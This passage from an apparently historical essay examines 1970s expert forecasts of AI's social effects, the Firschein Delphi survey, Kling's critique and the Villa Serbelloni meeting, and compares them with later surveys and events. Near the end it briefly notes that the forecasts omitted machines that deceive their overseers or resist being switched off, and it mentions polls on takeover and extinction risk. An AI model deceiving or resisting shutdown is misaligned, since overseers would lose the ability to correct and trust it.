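Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, offered a different suspicion, that people with no real idea when a technology will come may choose something between 10 and 50 years because less than 10 seems rash and more than 50 seems overconfident. Michie's respondents fit this only partly, since 41 percent chose more than 50 years.

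### Later surveys

In a survey by Müller and Bostrom that Muehlhauser considered the best available in 2015, highly cited AI scientists gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, which was less than 50 years away. Muehlhauser estimated by eye that the typical forecast date had been getting later by about a year every year.

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and published the results in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The forecast date for the same chance of automating every occupation was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap shows how much the wording still matters.

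The researchers had also become more worried, as far as the questions can be compared. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Michie's poll had offered words instead of percentages, and respondents could have meant very different probabilities by a "substantial" risk of takeover.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, repeatedly asks the same experts for the probabilities of events that outsiders can check. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That doesn't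 make the 60 percent forecast wrong, but if the chance had been the same each year through 2040, it would have been only about 6 percent for 2026. The typical expert seems to have expected the event too late, whereas the 1973 experts had expected most of their machines decades too soon.

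## What did the experts think AI would do to society?

The experts expected the machines to be useful, but they also thought that some would put people out of work or help governments monitor citizens. Firschein and colleagues had asked them how likely and how desirable each product's applications and wider implications were, and in 1974 published some of the results in short descriptions of nine products. The descriptions give likelihood in words such as "very possible" and "doubtful" and include no scores for desirability, so readers have to infer what the panel disliked from phrases such as "potentially serious". They also do not show where panel members disagreed, and may include some of the authors' own views.

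| Product | Uses and benefits | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Talking typewriter | Dictation; written records of trials and meetings | "Very possible" that secretaries would lose their jobs or see them change |
| Voice-response order taker | More efficient and accurate selling; control of devices by telephone | Probable loss of some jobs; new shopping habits; perhaps different kinds of shops |
| Automatic identification system | Control of secure areas; safer business transactions | Apprehension that governments would monitor individuals |
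| Automatic diagnostician | Better care for people far from medical centers | Likely changes to doctors' role and training; possibly longer lives and more population pressure |
| Industrial robot | Better and more reliable goods; perhaps safer factories | Possible loss of production jobs, a "potentially serious" problem |
| Robot tutor | Teaching adapted to each student | None given |
| Universal game player | Home entertainment; possibly more interest in intellectual games | "Somewhat doubtful" that it would draw people away from television |
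| Automated intelligence system | Research, medicine, law and publishing; new information for government policy | Government monitoring of citizens' actions |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Replacement of hearts, livers and lungs; possibly people adapted to severe environments | Legal questions about when such a person is dead; "doubtful" that lives would be much longer |

Job loss is the most common worry in these descriptions, but it is listed as a serious problem only for the industrial robot. It is not obvious why it would be less serious for secretaries. The robot tutor, oddly, has no listed side effects, though a machine that taught nearly as well as a person would presumably affect teachers.

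Government monitoring comes up twice. It is something people fear in the description of the identification system. The description of the automated intelligence system lists it, without any objection, as something a government could do with the machine, along with improving its policies.

The panel seems to have valued the medical products most. Rob Kling, an information scientist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence*, a response to the survey, that the panel judged the automatic diagnostician and the model of a patient's body to be of "high-potential significance". A harmful product can also be significant, but the benefits listed for the diagnostician suggest that the panel meant the term as praise.

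### What the authors told engineers

Firschein and his coauthors addressed their own broader conclusions to engineers, who they believed had "more than ordinary power" to choose which technologies to develop. They did not think uncertainty about the future was a reason to wait, since people already made decisions with long-lasting effects, such as designing buildings to last a hundred years.

The experts worried that people might have less to do with one another if machines could provide care, conversation, companionship and even "physical gratification". They said they did not know what would follow and suggested that behavioral scientists study it. They also thought that people might suffer psychologically as machines took over activities that had seemed uniquely human. Fewer people might make the important decisions, and society might come to depend completely on machines for tasks such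 as economic forecasting.

Firschein and his coauthors were most specific about physical safety. Some laboratory robots could already move fast and forcefully enough to injure someone. The coauthors asked whether a designer should be free to send such a machine into streets and homes without review. Similarly, they asked who decides whether a formula that a machine applies in place of human judgement is antisocial, and who checks it.

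In response, the authors proposed a review board modeled on those that dealt with safety and ethics in medicine. It would inform the public and decision-makers about possible dangers, recommend laws, and set standards and guidelines for robots that worked near people. The proposal was practical for 1974, but they suggested drawing the members from the AI community and adding legal and political advisers "as required", so the people whose work was under review could have had most of the votes.

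### Kling's response

Social effects were a small part of the 1973 conference. In IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1973), the survey is the only paper with "society" in its title, and it shared a session with papers on chess and organic chemistry. The conference also held an informal session on social implications, but Kling complained that it focused on AI as a kind of theoretical psychology and on remote possibilities such as an automated judge, and neglected the more likely products in the survey.

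SIGART (1973) published Kling's article that October, two months after the conference. Kling called the survey the first comprehensive study of AI's possible impacts and "a serious venture", but thought its methods limited what anyone could conclude from it.

The first problem was that some items had no social context. The panel had to judge "increased utility of data bases, since data is better used and organized", which does not specify whose data it is or who uses it. Most people think better information is good, so they are likely to approve, though they might object if their employer were using their medical records. Another item, "greater opportunity for censorship", did not specify who would censor whom. If Kling was right, the desirability scores for such items would mostly reflect how the experts felt about the words "utility" and "censorship".

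Kling's second criticism was that judging social effects takes skill in sociology, politics and economics, which a panel of technologists may not have. Better databases, for example, give power to whoever uses them. Large public bureaucracies were major users in 1973, so they would gain power over individual citizens, and the change might be hard to reverse. Kling suggested adding a second panel of specialists in assessing social effects, while conceding that this would have cost more and taken longer. A second panel would have improved the study, and could also have shown whether AI experts judged their own products more favorably than other people did.

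Kling also disagreed with the survey's approach of starting from a product and predicting its effects on society. Kling thought the effects depended mainly on which organizations could afford the product and what they wanted to do with it. A company called Mead was developing a computer system that found legal precedents. It could have helped any lawyer without access to a large library, but it cost about $50,000 a year, so only the larger firms could buy it. The FBI could easily have added case outcomes to its computerized arrest files, so that a record would show whether the person had been convicted, but it did not.

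The same reasoning made Kling doubtful about the medical products the panel had rated highly. Middle-class Americans already had good care, while many poor and rural people did not, and government programs had done little to change this. Kling expected expensive equipment to strengthen hospitals and research institutions first and only slowly reach the people who most needed care. The panel had expected the diagnostician to help patients far from medical centers. The 2025 test of Google's diagnostic system cannot settle the disagreement because it measured the quality of consultations, not access to them.

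Kling's argument about cost has turned out to be only partly right. Many people now use general-purpose AI systems for free, including for medical and legal questions, so price is less of a barrier than he expected. He foresaw that computers would cost a few hundred dollars in the 1980s, but thought the cost of gathering data would keep legal information expensive. The FBI example is stronger because it does not depend on price.

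### The meeting at the Villa Serbelloni

Michie's 1972 meeting at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como had a similar problem with its choice of experts. Nine of the ten participants came from machine intelligence research or related industries. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Powell found in the archives that the villa's director, William Olson, thought the group "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

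The group nevertheless produced a long list of possible effects. Besides the dangers already mentioned, the list included city control systems that disregard human values, new means of "social detection, persuasion and coercion", and cutthroat international competition in machine intelligence. The possible benefits included computer aids for artists and writers and a major contribution to science. The group could not agree whether merging people with computers into "mixed societies" would be good or bad.

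Participants discussed remedies, such as state control of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. In their signed conclusion, they acknowledged that important social consequences of computing "can now be seen", but they recommended no action and said machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell sees a contradiction here and thinks two things help explain it.

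One was confidence in AI. McCarthy had planned to tell the meeting that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies, which would make it sensible to wait. This was itself speculation, although McCarthy thought it was too early to speculate. The other was money. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting about threats, including unemployment and military dangers, with a title that mentioned the "social responsibility" of researchers. By the time it took place, the title mentioned only "social implications", and the agenda included benefits. Michie knew by then that Lighthill's report was likely to harm his funding. Powell suggests that this influenced the change, which is plausible, but a meeting on the effects of a technology would normally consider benefits anyway.

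Michie himself remained interested. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to arrange another meeting in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not get enough money or participants. He later invited a historian and a Labour politician as well as AI researchers.

Powell's main criticism does not apply to Firschein's group, which never claimed that it was too early to speculate. Firschein's group asked about particular machines, most of which the panel expected within a decade or so, whereas the Serbelloni group had concentrated on machines with roughly human intelligence. Firschein's group also published its findings, and the review board it proposed would have given someone a job to do.

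Some of the criticism does apply to the Delphi authors, though. Powell faults the Serbelloni group for being willing to name risks but not to change the course of its research. The Delphi authors wanted rules for finished machines, and their 1974 article did not discuss whether any line of research should slow down or stop. Like the Serbelloni group, they relied on insiders, and unlike Kling, they paid little attention to what organizations were already doing with computers.

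### Jobs, monitoring and human company

The prediction about secretaries was partly right, but for the wrong reason. Typing jobs disappeared well before dictation software could match a typist, because word processors and personal computers made it easy for people to write and correct their own letters. The worry about production workers is harder to check. Simpler robots have replaced some of them, but the panel meant a robot that could see and do many kinds of assembly. The BMW robots' work was too narrow to show how such machines will affect factory employment.

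The fear that governments would use identification systems to monitor people was justified. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in public places and compared them with lists of wanted people, leading to 962 arrests. Since February 2025, European Union law has banned police from most live scanning of this kind, with exceptions such as searches for kidnapping victims. The technology is much the same in both places, so the contrast supports Kling's view that a product's effects depend heavily on who may use it and for what.

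The evidence on AI's effect on human company is still weak. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published an experiment in 2025 in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialize less with other people. But participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it. Firschein and his coauthors were right to take the possibility seriously and to say that they did not know what would happen.

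### What was missing

Neither the nine descriptions nor the items Kling quoted include a machine that deceives the people in charge of it or resists being switched off. The authors thought of an unsafe machine as a strong, unpredictable robot that might run into a child. They knew of the larger worry, because their paper reprinted Michie's poll, which included a question about takeover by machines.

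The forecast also omits machines that write false news stories or imitate a real person's voice, and criminals who use AI to break into computers. Nearly all nine products take in information and recognize, sort or answer something, and none is meant to produce essays or pictures. Two other present concerns are that AI systems copy prejudices from the examples they learn from and that companies train them on people's writing without permission. Both would have been hard to foresee when programmers still entered most of a system's knowledge by hand.

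The absence of weapons is harder to excuse, because people at the 1973 conference were openly worried about the Pentagon's funding of AI research. At a session led by Andee Rubin of MIT, attendees asked officials from ARPA, the Air Force and the National Science Foundation why they funded AI and what they wanted from it. SIGART described the discussion as "lively and often heated". Some researchers hoped to avoid helping the military by taking money from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, instead. Kling thought this would make little difference, because military scientists could read the published results and would be failing at their jobs if they didn't try to use them.
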